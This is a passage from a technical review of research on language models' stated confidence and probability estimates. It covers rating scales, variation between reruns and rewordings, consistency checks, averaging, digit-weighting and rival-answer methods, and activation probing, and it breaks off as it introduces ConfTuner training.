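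The number of levels can't explain the gain, because the 21 values on a 0–20 scale correspond exactly to the multiples of five on a 0–100 scale, and GPT-5.2 already gave multiples of five 94% of the time. If 0–20 helps, it must be because the model distributes its answers differently. The reported entropies suggest that it does. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's entropy rose from 1.48 bits on 0–100 to 2.85 bits on 0–20, which is equivalent to using about seven equally common levels instead of about three. But the added variety is useful only if the model gives higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right.

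### Testing the advantage without a cut-off

The cut-offs for high confidence are a problem for this comparison. Dai and Wang used 0.9 and 0.95, and counted only numbers strictly above the cut-off as high. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top value counts as high, so a 9 out of 10 is low confidence. On the 0–100 scale, a 95 is high with the 0.9 cut-off but low with the 0.95 one, and 95 was the most common answer for two of the six main models. Dai and Wang don't specify in their results tables which cut-off they used.

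To see how much this can matter, suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and rates its confidence in each answer out of 100. It rates 200 right answers and 20 wrong ones at 100, 400 right answers and 40 wrong ones at 95, and the rest at 80 or less. If only confidence above 0.95 (95 out of 100) counts as high, only the answers rated 100 qualify. These are 25% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.61.

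Suppose that on the 0–20 scale the model writes 20 for everything it previously rated 95 or 100. High confidence then covers 75% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and sensitivity doubles to 1.20. Yet the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it uses one fewer level.

Something like this could have happened in the experiment. On MMLU, 61% of GPT-5.2's answers on the 0–20 scale were multiples of five. Those multiples correspond to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, so many answers that would have been 90 or 95 on the longer scale may have become 20. Repeating the tests with other prompts and levels of randomness doesn't rule this out if the repeats used the same cut-offs.

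The same problem affects the results for raised lower limits. On the 60–100 scale, an answer of 95 converts to 0.875 and counts as low with either cut-off, so some of the drop in sensitivity on that scale may come from the conversion.

Discrimination can be measured without a threshold, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale, so those results can't show which scale is best. They acknowledge that the measure they use to compare scales depends on a threshold, and they leave an analysis without one to future work.

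Some of the paper's discrimination figures conflict with its hit rates. Gemini's hit rates imply that about 60% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 100. Even if its confidence scores below 100 separated right from wrong answers perfectly, its discrimination over the three question sets could average at most about 0.62, but the paper reports 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the maximum is about 0.69 and the reported value is 0.74. Either the hit rates or the discrimination figures must be wrong, which is a reason for caution about other small differences in the paper.

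One measure that Dai and Wang report for every scale, expected calibration error, doesn't use the cut-offs. It groups answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The error was lowest on the 0–20 scale for all six main models. For GPT-5.2, it was 0.05 on 0–20 and 0.08 on 0–100. But this measures calibration rather than discrimination, and the result depends on the bins.

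| Model, on MMLU | Bins | Calibration error on 0–100 | Calibration error on 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal number of answers | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Equal number of answers | 0.078 | 0.075 |

When each bin holds the same number of answers, the advantage of the 0–20 scale shrinks to 0.003 for both models, so most of the apparent improvement in calibration comes from how calibration was measured.

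Merdjanovska and her co-authors compare two other scales without using a cut-off. They reject a model's answers one confidence level at a time, starting with the lowest, and calculate the accuracy of the rest at each stage. The area under the resulting curve summarises how useful the confidence is for deciding which answers to reject, with higher values being better. Confidence assigned at random gives an area of about 0.65 to 0.67.

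| Model | 0–100 scale | 0–9 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.771 | 0.773 |

A ten-level confidence scale worked as well as a 101-level one. When Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged the confidence from four replies, the 101-level scale did better by 0.006 for Qwen3-32B and 0.002 for Claude, which is too little to favour either scale.

A fair comparison depends on how the calculation treats tied answers, which have the same stated confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues use steps between the available thresholds, so that tied answers are accepted or rejected together. A common alternative draws a straight line between thresholds, as if a user could accept some tied answers and reject others. This raises Qwen3-32B's result on the 0–100 scale from 0.713 to 0.758 and moves one method, which measures confidence by how often four replies agree, from last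 to first among the five tested.

They didn't test 0–20, so it could still be better than both of their scales. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* mainly examined how the wording around an answer affects confidence measures. In a small check, changing the scale from 0.0–1.0 to whole numbers from 0 to 100 left that effect about as large. This suggests the choice of scale is less important for that experiment, but the check didn't test which scale gives the most informative numbers.

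The 0–20 scale is a reasonable choice, since a calibrated forecaster loses very little accuracy by rounding to the nearest five percentage points. The evidence that it makes models better judges of their own answers is weak. Someone with the original replies could test whether it does by measuring how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on each scale.

### When the correct probability is known

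In Dai and Wang's experiment, each answer was either right or wrong, so nobody knew what confidence the model should have had on a particular question. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used problems whose correct probability can be calculated. For example, if 10% of machines have a fault, and a test flags 90% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones, a flagged machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. The right reply is 50 on a 0–100 scale and 6.5 on a 0–13 scale.

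The main test of scales was part of P1, an experiment that Jhang preregistered, meaning he or she fixed the plan before the data came in. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-26B, Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B and Spark-X2.6 answered 16 probability problems on scales of 0–100, 0–13 and 0–15. The problems gave their information as either percentages or frequencies, and each model answered every version twice, giving 768 answers in total. The error is the average distance between the answers and the correct probabilities, in percentage points, after conversion to a common scale.

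| Information in the problem | Change in error on 0–13, compared with 0–100 | Change in error on 0–15, compared with 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | +6.8 points (4.3 to 9.2) | +6.8 points (4.9 to 8.8) |
| Frequencies | +8.2 points (5.7 to 10.5) | +11.5 points (7.6 to 16.1) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals, which Jhang widened to allow for several comparisons. All four increases are statistically significant.

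Lost resolution can't explain them. Even if the models had to answer in whole numbers, rounding could move a probability by at most 3.8 points on 0–13 and 3.3 points on 0–15, and every interval in the table lies above those limits. The models must have made other errors, most likely because they had trouble converting a probability to an unfamiliar scale.

One reason to try unusual scales was to stop models from copying a number from the problem. When the problem contained percentages, 31% of answers on a 0–100 scale repeated a number from it, compared with about 1% on 0–13 and 2% on 0–15. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a figure such as 90 can't be a valid answer on a scale that ends at 13. When Jhang converted the answers back to percentages before comparing them, the smaller scales didn't significantly change the share of matches. They also didn't make the answers more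 accurate.

An earlier exploratory experiment had mixed results. It used five scales and allowed decimals on all of them, so a shorter scale didn't limit the number of possible answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points on problems of the same kind, combining four ways of asking for the estimate.

| Model | 0–7 | 0–13 | 0–15 | 0–23 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.5 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
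| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 21.4 | 25.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |

Gemma did much better on 0–100, Qwen3-8B did much worse, and the scale made little difference to the other two. A fifth model, gpt-oss-120b, used explicit reasoning and had errors of about 0.3 points or less on every scale. The exploratory results rest on only 32 answers per cell, so the preregistered experiment deserves more weight. But the gpt-oss-120b results suggest that a model that can do the calculation reliably can also do the conversion, so the penalty for unusual scales may be small for the strongest current models.

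The exploratory experiment also included simpler problems that required a weighted average of two groups. On these, all five models, including Qwen3-8B, had their lowest error on the 0–100 scale. GPT-4o-mini's error was 8.2 points on that scale and between 15 and 20 on the others.

Jhang's results and those of Dai and Wang can both hold because Dai and Wang measure whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, while Jhang measures how far a stated probability is from the correct one. Suppose the correct probabilities for three events are 20%, 50% and 80%, and a model answers 5, 8 and 11 on a 0–13 scale, which convert to 38%, 62% and 85%. The answers are in the right order, but their average error is about 12 percentage points. If the same model answered 20, 50 and 50 on a 0–100 scale, the average error would fall to 10 points, but the model would no longer distinguish the second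 event from the third.

The tasks differ too. The problems in P1 supplied percentages or frequencies, and a model had to convert its result into thirteenths or fifteenths, whereas a model rating its confidence in a quiz answer has no calculated percentage to convert. The 0–20 scale is also easier than either of Jhang's short scales because each step is exactly five percentage points. Jhang's experiments don't show that a 0–20 scale increases error, but they do show that a shorter scale doesn't necessarily reduce it. For forecasts and calculated risks, where the exact value matters, percentages remain the better-supported choice.

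### Numbers and words in machine translation

Researchers can also replace the numbers with words. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, two older models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, rated their confidence in each word of translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Human annotators had already marked the errors. In one version, the models gave a number from 0.0 to 1.0. In the other, they chose one of six labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which the researchers converted to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

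Letting the models choose their own numbers added little resolution. They used only multiples of 0.1, which gave them at most 11 levels, compared with six on the verbal scale. Aya23 used multiples of 0.2 for 97% of words, so its numerical scale was almost identical to the verbal one. Llama3-70B did so for 49%. The instructions may have contributed to this, since they told the models to give about 0.2 or less to words they were unsure of and 0.8 or more to words they were certain of.

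| Measure | Aya23, numbers | Aya23, words | Llama3-70B, numbers | Llama3-70B, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Numbers separated correct words from errors slightly better, while the verbal labels were much better calibrated. Changing the values the researchers assigned to the labels would change the calibration error, but not how well the labels separated correct words from errors. The models mostly underestimated how often their translations were correct, and counting "very certain" as 1.0 helped offset this.

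The extra levels may not explain the better discrimination, because the task also changed. In the numerical version, the models had to look for subtle shifts in meaning, tone and style, while in the verbal version they had to look for major and minor translation errors. Aya23 used almost the same number of levels in both versions, yet its discrimination differed by 0.07, which suggests that the wording of the task mattered more than the number of levels. A cleaner test would change only the answer options.

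## How far a model's number moves when it is asked again

Wording effects like the one in the translation experiment limit how precisely anyone can interpret a single number. If rewording a question moves a model's answer by ten points, a one-point difference between two answers is no evidence that the model rates one event as more likely than the other.

A model's stated probability can change when someone runs the same prompt again, rewords the request, or gives the model a different answer or different surrounding text. Asking logically linked questions is another check, because their probabilities must be consistent with each other.

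### Running the same prompt again

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models for the probability that a late-stage cancer trial would run to completion, repeating the same prompt six times for each of 150 trials. The median standard deviation between runs was about two percentage points for every model. Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers varied this much even at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to remove random choice.

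The median doesn't show how differently DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved across trials. Its forecast never changed on 43% of them and jumped between 0 and 100 on 21%. Recall may also have made all four models' forecasts steadier, since most of the trials ended before the models' training did and the models could often identify them.

A system that works through a question in several steps has more chances to vary. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system in which a model lists the factors bearing on an event and estimates how strongly each one counts for or against it. Across five complete runs on each of 50 Polymarket questions, the standard deviation averaged 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4-mini, and it was ten points or more on 4% to 6% of the questions.

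These figures set a rough limit on how finely single replies can be compared. If each reply has a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two replies has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so they have to differ by about 5.5 points before random variation becomes an unlikely explanation. If each reply has a standard deviation of four points, they have to differ by about 11.

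A later request may also reach a different model. Fezzi had collected forecasts for the same trials a few days earlier, and Google had since started serving a newer Gemini model under the same name. Gemini's discrimination rose from 0.815 to 0.868.

### Rewording the request

Xia and colleagues separately reworded the instruction to answer a question and the request for confidence. Stated confidence varied by an average standard deviation of 1.4 points across ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question", and by 8.7 points across seven versions of the request for confidence.

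Three of those seven asked for a probability from 0 to 1, from 0 to 10 or as a percentage. Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked the model to choose from 13 phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain". As printed, the "certainty" version also changed the scale to 0–10, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the word.

Part of the 8.7 points comes from converting phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" counted as 95%, so a model that answered 100% in one version and "almost certain" in another appeared to move five points, though it had chosen the top of the scale both times. The numerical versions agreed with each other better than with the phrases, and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were especially inconsistent when they had to pick a phrase from a multiple-choice list. So switching only between 0–1 and percentages probably moves the number by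 less than 8.7 points.

The 1.4-point average is a low estimate of how much rewording a question can change a model's stated confidence. Xia and colleagues compared only replies whose answers meant the same thing, which excluded 12% to 36% of the prompts, depending on the question set. Some cases were also far more extreme than the average. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to all ten versions of a question about the element with the symbol Ti, but stated 100% confidence in five of them and 0% in the other five.

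A model's stated confidence can change little when the prompt is reworded and still be inaccurate. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested open models with one to eight billion parameters on five versions of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard ten-option questions, five models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed this gap by less than ten points for four of the five.

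Rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy, and its stated confidence should then change too. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that putting the instruction before the text, away from the request for an answer, cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at classifying news stories from 75% to 28%. A model that stated 90% confidence under both versions would look robust, but its number would be far more misleading under the version with 28% accuracy. Rewording can also stop a model from giving a readable confidence. Under one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave one for only 0.2% of film-review sentences.

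### Changing what the model sees

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* includes an experiment in which the model does not choose the answer it rates. The researchers inserted an answer where the model's own would normally go and let the model write only the probability. They tested five open models of seven to nine billion parameters on four sets of questions, without telling the models where the answers came from.

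| Change in the supplied answer | Average change in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| From the model's own reply to the same answer, supplied again | 2.2 points at most, for any model and question set |
| From one accepted form of a correct answer to the standard form | +15.2 points |
| From another model's wrong answer to the correct answer | +5.6 points |
| From another model's wrong answer to the model's own wrong answer | +4.4 points |

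Changing the form of a correct answer changed confidence nearly three times as much as replacing a plausible wrong answer with the correct one. The correct answer received the same confidence as the wrong one in 46% of pairs and lower confidence in 22%. In TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the wrong answer received 1.9 points more confidence on average when the correct answer appeared in its less usual form.

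The models did react to implausible answers, giving an average confidence of only 18% when the researchers supplied the answer to an unrelated question. Stated confidence in these models therefore seems to depend heavily on whether an answer is of the right kind and in a familiar form. The models' own correct answers matched the standard form 77% of the time and the less usual form only 18% of the time. The researchers ran this experiment only on the five small models, so larger ones may do better.

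Xia and colleagues found a similar weakness in a group that included much larger models. They drew ten answers to each question and sorted them by meaning. The difference in stated confidence between two answers was only three to eight points larger when their meanings differed than when they were equivalent. This extra difference averaged 8.9 points when one answer was right and the other wrong, and 8.4 points when both were right or both were wrong. Someone who asks a model to rate several candidate answers will therefore learn little from a gap of a few points.

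Implicit confidence, which researchers calculate from the token probabilities of an answer, moves even more when the surrounding text changes. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each answer fixed and measured its length-adjusted probability after two different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence. Implicit confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers better after the original prompt, with discrimination rising from 0.57 to 0.76, while stated confidence stayed at 0.70. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt clearly reversed which of the two ranked answers better. A threshold chosen for implicit confidence under one prompt can therefore fail under another.

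### Probabilities that have to fit together

A forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% must be wrong about at least one of them, and anyone can tell this without waiting for the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten tests of this kind. For instance, the probability of A and B together can't exceed that of A alone. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. For an event at $a$ and its opposite at $b$, the profit is

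$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

With 50% and 60%, $V$ is about 0.01, the threshold for failing a test. With 50% and 51%, it is only 0.0001, so the test allows for small random differences between runs. A total that is ten points away from 100% produces a larger $V$ when the probabilities are near the ends of the scale. With 89% and 1%, $V$ is 0.057.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, are now old. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 14 questions, each in a separate session, about whether a share's next-day return would fall in a given range. Their measure can be read as the largest change, in percentage points, that any of the 14 probabilities needs when they are adjusted as little as possible to make them consistent with each other.

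The average misfit was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. True probabilities always fit together, so at least one of the 14 stated probabilities must be wrong by at least the size of the misfit. The prompt asked for four decimal places, so the last digit represents hundredths of a percentage point. Even GPT-OSS-120B's average misfit was about 20 times that size, so its last digit had no reliable meaning.

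In one particularly bad case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.7% to the two combined, 3.3 points more than their sum. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made such errors worse, in some cases about tenfold. The probabilities became less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee or said their phone battery was at 70%, and were least coherent when the user expressed optimism or offered a gut feeling of 70%.

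Random variation between runs explains little of the contradiction between a model's answers to different questions. GPT-OSS-120B gave exactly the same number in all five runs 95% of the time, so its numbers were repeatable to four decimal places, but they still contradicted each other across questions. The contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt.

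*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two consistency checks covering the possible outcomes of a single event. This may be because the models gave those probabilities in one reply, which would have let them make the numbers fit. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* argues that a system that handles each event separately will usually contradict itself, because it may use different evidence each time. In its US election example, one forecast might rest on nomination procedures and a linked one on the state of the economy.

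More coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also cites evidence that training models on the outcomes of their forecasts reduces contradictions, even though the training doesn't target them. But making forecasts more coherent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy some of their coherence tests, the forecasts did no better on the other tests and became no more accurate. For example, if a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, changing these to 45% and 55% makes them add up to 100%, but both may still be wrong.

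### What averaging can remove

Averaging reduces errors that differ from one reply to the next. If replies have a standard deviation of $s$ and their errors are independent, the average of $n$ replies has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$. If $s$ is six points, the average of nine replies is typically within about two points of the average of a very large number of replies.

That long-run average may itself be wrong. Every run uses the same model, with the same training and usually the same evidence, so the runs share some of their errors. If the shared error is $b$, the typical distance from the true probability is

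$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}}$$

The table shows the result for a spread of six points and a shared error of eight.

| Replies averaged | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 3.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 8.2 points |
| 36 | 1.0 point | 8.1 points |

Averaging nine replies cuts the random error by two thirds but the total error by less than a fifth. The replies would agree closely enough to justify giving the model's own estimate as 71% instead of 70%, but the total error would still be too large to justify that precision about the chance of the event.

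Fezzi's results show that systematic error can matter much more than variation between runs. When runs have a spread of two points, averaging any number of them can improve the Brier score by at most 0.0004, about half the amount that rounding calibrated forecasts to the nearest ten points would worsen it. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts averaged 66%, while 75% of the trials ran to completion. Correcting its forecasts with Platt scaling improved its Brier score from 0.101 to 0.091, about 25 times the most that averaging could achieve, but the correction required trials with known outcomes.

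Averaging should help much more with a model whose replies vary widely. If DeepSeek answers 0 in half of its runs on a trial and 100 in the other half, a single reply has an expected Brier score of 0.50, while the average of 50% scores 0.25. Measuring a model's spread is therefore worthwhile before paying for repeated runs.

Different models share fewer errors than runs of one model do, but they can still have the same bias. All four of Fezzi's models predicted too few completions, and their average forecast would have been 68%, still seven points too low. Averaging also produced a worse ranking than Claude alone. When the prompt left out the number of enrolled patients, which partly gave away the outcome, the four-model average had a discrimination of 0.860, compared with 0.899 for Claude.

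Averaging replies can reduce the effect of wording only if the prompts are worded differently. Repeated runs of one prompt all share the same wording effect, so it stays in the average. With several wordings, part of the effect becomes random error, which averaging reduces. If the effects of seven wordings were independent, averaging would shrink a spread of 8.7 points to 3.3. Xia and colleagues measured only the spread, so whether such an average is also closer to the hit rate remains to be tested.

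### A number that never moves

A model that always answers 95% passes every test of repetition and rewording, and averaging a thousand of its replies still gives 95%. Like the constant estimator described earlier, it can't help a reader decide which answers to check. If the model is right 70% of the time, its Brier score is 0.273, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

A single question can't distinguish a model that always states the same confidence from a well-informed one. Xia and colleagues describe a Qwen model that correctly named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs and stated 95% under all ten wordings. That confidence is reasonable for an easy question, but it would be uninformative if the model also stated 95% for hard ones. Linked questions can expose the problem without outcome data. For example, if a model gives 95% to both an event and its opposite,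 the total is 190% when it should be 100%.

Movement between runs is more informative when compared with the differences between questions. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses, about 96% of the variance lay between responses and the rest between repeated runs. For probabilities, a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and four points between runs would give the same share. Such a model separates questions consistently, unlike one that always answers 95%. However, the share doesn't measure accuracy, since replacing every probability $p$ with $1-p$ would leave it unchanged.

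## Finer signals inside the model than in the number it states

A model that gives 95% confidence for almost every answer may be unable to distinguish its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, or it may be able to distinguish them and still write 95%. Repeating the question can't settle which is true, because both kinds of model would write 95% again.

A better test is to take the answers with the same stated confidence and check whether some other signal still ranks the right ones above the wrong ones. Suppose a model states 95% for 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. Within this group, the stated number has a discrimination of 0.50 because every comparison is a tie. Suppose the token probabilities split the group in half, with 47 right answers in the upper half and 33 in the lower. This split has a discrimination of 0.72, so the model had made a distinction that its stated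 number didn't show.

The example also shows the difference between correcting overconfidence and distinguishing more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Stating 95% for all 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.183. Changing every 95% to 80% corrects the overconfidence and improves the score to 0.160. Stating 94% for one half and 66% for the other improves it to 0.140, and only this last step needs the extra signal. An improved score on a whole test set can combine both effects.

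### Averaging over the digits a model might have written

When a model writes 95, it has usually given some probability to other numbers too. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these alternatives to calculate a finer value. Their method takes the model's token probabilities for the tens digit and the units digit, and adds the two averages:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

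Suppose a model states a confidence of 95 in an answer. For the tens digit, it assigned a probability of 0.7 to 9 and 0.3 to 8, and for the units digit, 0.7 to 5 and 0.3 to 0. Weighting the digits by these probabilities gives 63 + 24 = 87 for the tens and 3.5 for the units, a total of 90.5. If the model also states 95 for another answer, but with a probability of 0.99 on each written digit and the rest on the same alternatives, the total is about 94.9, so the two answers are no longer tied.

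The calculation treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. The model generates the units digit after the tens digit, so the available probabilities for the units digit apply only after the 9 it wrote. After an 8, a different units digit might have been most likely. In the example, this can shift the result by at most 1.7 points.

The number 100 is a bigger problem because the formula, as printed, has places for only two digits and would count the 1 that begins "100" as a ten. If a model split its probability between 95 and 100, giving more of it to 100 would lower the result.

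On the film reviews described earlier, digit weighting increased Qwen3-32B's distinct confidence values from eight to 630. The table gives averages over four classification tasks. Selective accuracy, the area measure introduced earlier, tracks accuracy as a user rejects the least confident answers.

| Measure | Stated number | Digit-weighted number | Average of four stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
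| Selective accuracy (higher is better) | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.678 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.235 | 0.234 | 0.238 |
| Cost, relative to asking only for the answer | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.8 |

Weighting raised selective accuracy by 2.3 points without extra sampling and did about as well as averaging four replies. This makes sense because, for a fixed answer, the weighted number is roughly the average of a very large sample of stated numbers. Like averaging, weighting doesn't remove the model's bias, and calibration error hardly changed.

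### Why the gain may look larger than it is

When a model uses only a few confidence values, an evaluation can score it too high or too low. Many researchers use a function from the software library scikit-learn that draws straight lines between thresholds, which inflates the scores of such models. Drawing steps instead has the opposite problem, because it gives a higher score to any method that splits ties, even at random.

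Suppose a model states 90% for 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 95% for another 50, of which 90% are right. Its selective accuracy, calculated with steps, is 0.825. Adding random decimals to each stated confidence raises this to about 0.854, even though the decimals carry no information, because a user can then reject some of the 90% answers without rejecting them all.

Discrimination is a more reliable measure, because adding random decimals doesn't change it on average. Weighting raised it by only 0.009. If a third of the pairs of right and wrong answers had been tied, and weighting had only split those ties, discrimination among those pairs would have been about 0.53. The true figure could be higher or lower, because weighting also reordered some answers that weren't tied.

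The most practical result in the paper has the same weakness. To reach 98% accuracy on film reviews, a user had to reject 39.7% of answers without weighting and 28.1% with it. The published percentages imply that about 140 answers shared the confidence value at which the problem arose, and about seven of them were wrong. A user who rejected answers from this group at random could expect to reach 98% after rejecting about 26% of all answers. The comparison depends on one or two wrong answers. A fair test of digit weighting would therefore compare it with random decimals.

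### Weighting the candidate probabilities in a forecast

Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, apply a similar idea to whole numbers. Their system gives GPT-4o an event and related news and trends, then averages the probabilities the model might write, weighting each by its token probability. If the model gives a token probability of 0.5 to "70%", 0.2 each to "65%" and "75%", and 0.1 to "60%", the forecast is 69%.

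The system also reports the spread of the candidates, in this example a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Like the spread between repeated runs, this figure doesn't show how far the forecast is from the true chance of the event.

The system generated 150 forecasts on 15 topics in February 2024, and the researchers checked the outcomes in October. On a test set of 72, its Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o on its own. Repeated runs stayed within 1% of each other, but the researchers had set the model's randomness to the minimum, which would also make a stated number more consistent.

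These results don't show that the weighting improved accuracy, because the system also had news that the plain model lacked and used a further correction learned from the other half of the forecasts. The test set is also small. If the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 20 points, the gap of 0.050 would be only about two standard deviations. A more useful comparison would keep the news and the correction but replace the weighted average with the single most probable number.

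### Comparing confidence across rival answers

A model's confidence in an answer means less if the model is equally confident in other answers to the same question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that knows nothing about a person but assigns 60% confidence to the person being born in 1980 and 60% to 1990. They suggest that when a model knows little about a subject, merely reading a claim makes the model more willing to accept it.

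Their method, DiNCo, has the model generate rival answers and rate each one separately. If $f(a_0)$ is its confidence in the original answer and $f(a_k)$ its confidence in a rival, the corrected confidence is

$$c=\frac{f(a_0)}{\max\left(1,\ f(a_0)+\sum_k w_k f(a_k)\right)}$$

A small separate language model sets the weight $w_k$ close to 1 for a rival that contradicts the original answer and differs from the other rivals, and close to 0 for a rewording. Suppose a model has full confidence in its answers to two questions. For the first question, it also gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two rivals with weights of 1, so its corrected confidence is 1/2.5, or 40%. For the second, it gives the rivals 0, so its confidence stays at 100%. DiNCo then averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original.

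Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. The model gave so many answers full confidence that even the strictest threshold accepted 24% of the wrong ones. Among these tied answers, DiNCo still ranked right ones above wrong ones, as the within-value test requires. Over all the questions, dividing by the total raised discrimination from 0.817 to 0.853, and the complete method raised it to 0.879. The share of answer pairs with different confidence values rose from 67% to 99.8%.

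Paleka and colleagues had found that making forecasts more coherent did not make them more accurate. Coherence helped here because the total confidence tended to be higher when the model's own answer was wrong, so dividing by it lowered confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. Without the weights, the division reduced discrimination to 0.778, probably because rewordings of a right answer counted as its rivals.

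However, the researchers measured "full confidence" in this test by asking the model whether its answer was correct and taking the token probability of "yes" relative to "no", not by having the model write a number. They also tested larger models using written numbers, on the difficult factual questions in SimpleQA.

| Discrimination on SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence written next to the model's best guess | 0.632 | 0.566 |
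| DiNCo with written numbers | 0.605 | 0.697 |
| Share of sampled answers that agree | 0.750 | 0.748 |

DiNCo had a lower calibration error than the other two methods, but counting how often the model repeated its answer was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore had information that their written confidence left out. For these questions, the variation in their answers revealed more of it than additional written numbers did.

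### What the activations contain

A model calculates token probabilities in its last step. Before that, it passes long lists of numbers called activations from layer to layer for each token. Kumaran and colleagues searched these activations for the source of stated confidence. They showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with the answers it had given earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "no chance" to "almost certain".

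The researchers found that the model had already formed its confidence at the line break just after the answer, before it reached the request for a rating. To test whether the activations at the line break affected the rating, they changed them. Pushing them towards the pattern typical of high-confidence answers raised the stated confidence, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Copying the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The same changes one token later had no such effect.

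With a shorter prompt, the researchers blocked the model from reading the line break when it was about to write its confidence. This changed up to 21% of the ratings, about twice as many as blocking the question and answer instead. The model therefore seems to be at least partly retrieving a judgment it has already made, rather than working one out when asked.

The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, on top of the 10% that token probabilities explained. But a signal that predicts stated confidence may not predict whether the answer is right. An answer's average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with a discrimination of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

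Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared activations with stated confidence and with confidence based on token probabilities, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in token-based confidence. Once the researchers had accounted for the activations, neither kind of confidence helped to predict the other. They call both "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation.

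That richer representation was no better at identifying correct answers. A simple formula fitted to the activations separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token-based confidence. A more flexible formula or more training data might improve that result, but this experiment gives no reason to expect activations to sort Gemma's "almost certain" answers more finely than token probabilities can. A direct test would compare the two signals on those answers alone.

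### Training a model to state better numbers

Most users see only the number a model writes. *ConfTuner* trains models to write a more informative one, with a version of the Brier score that covers every confidence number the model might write:

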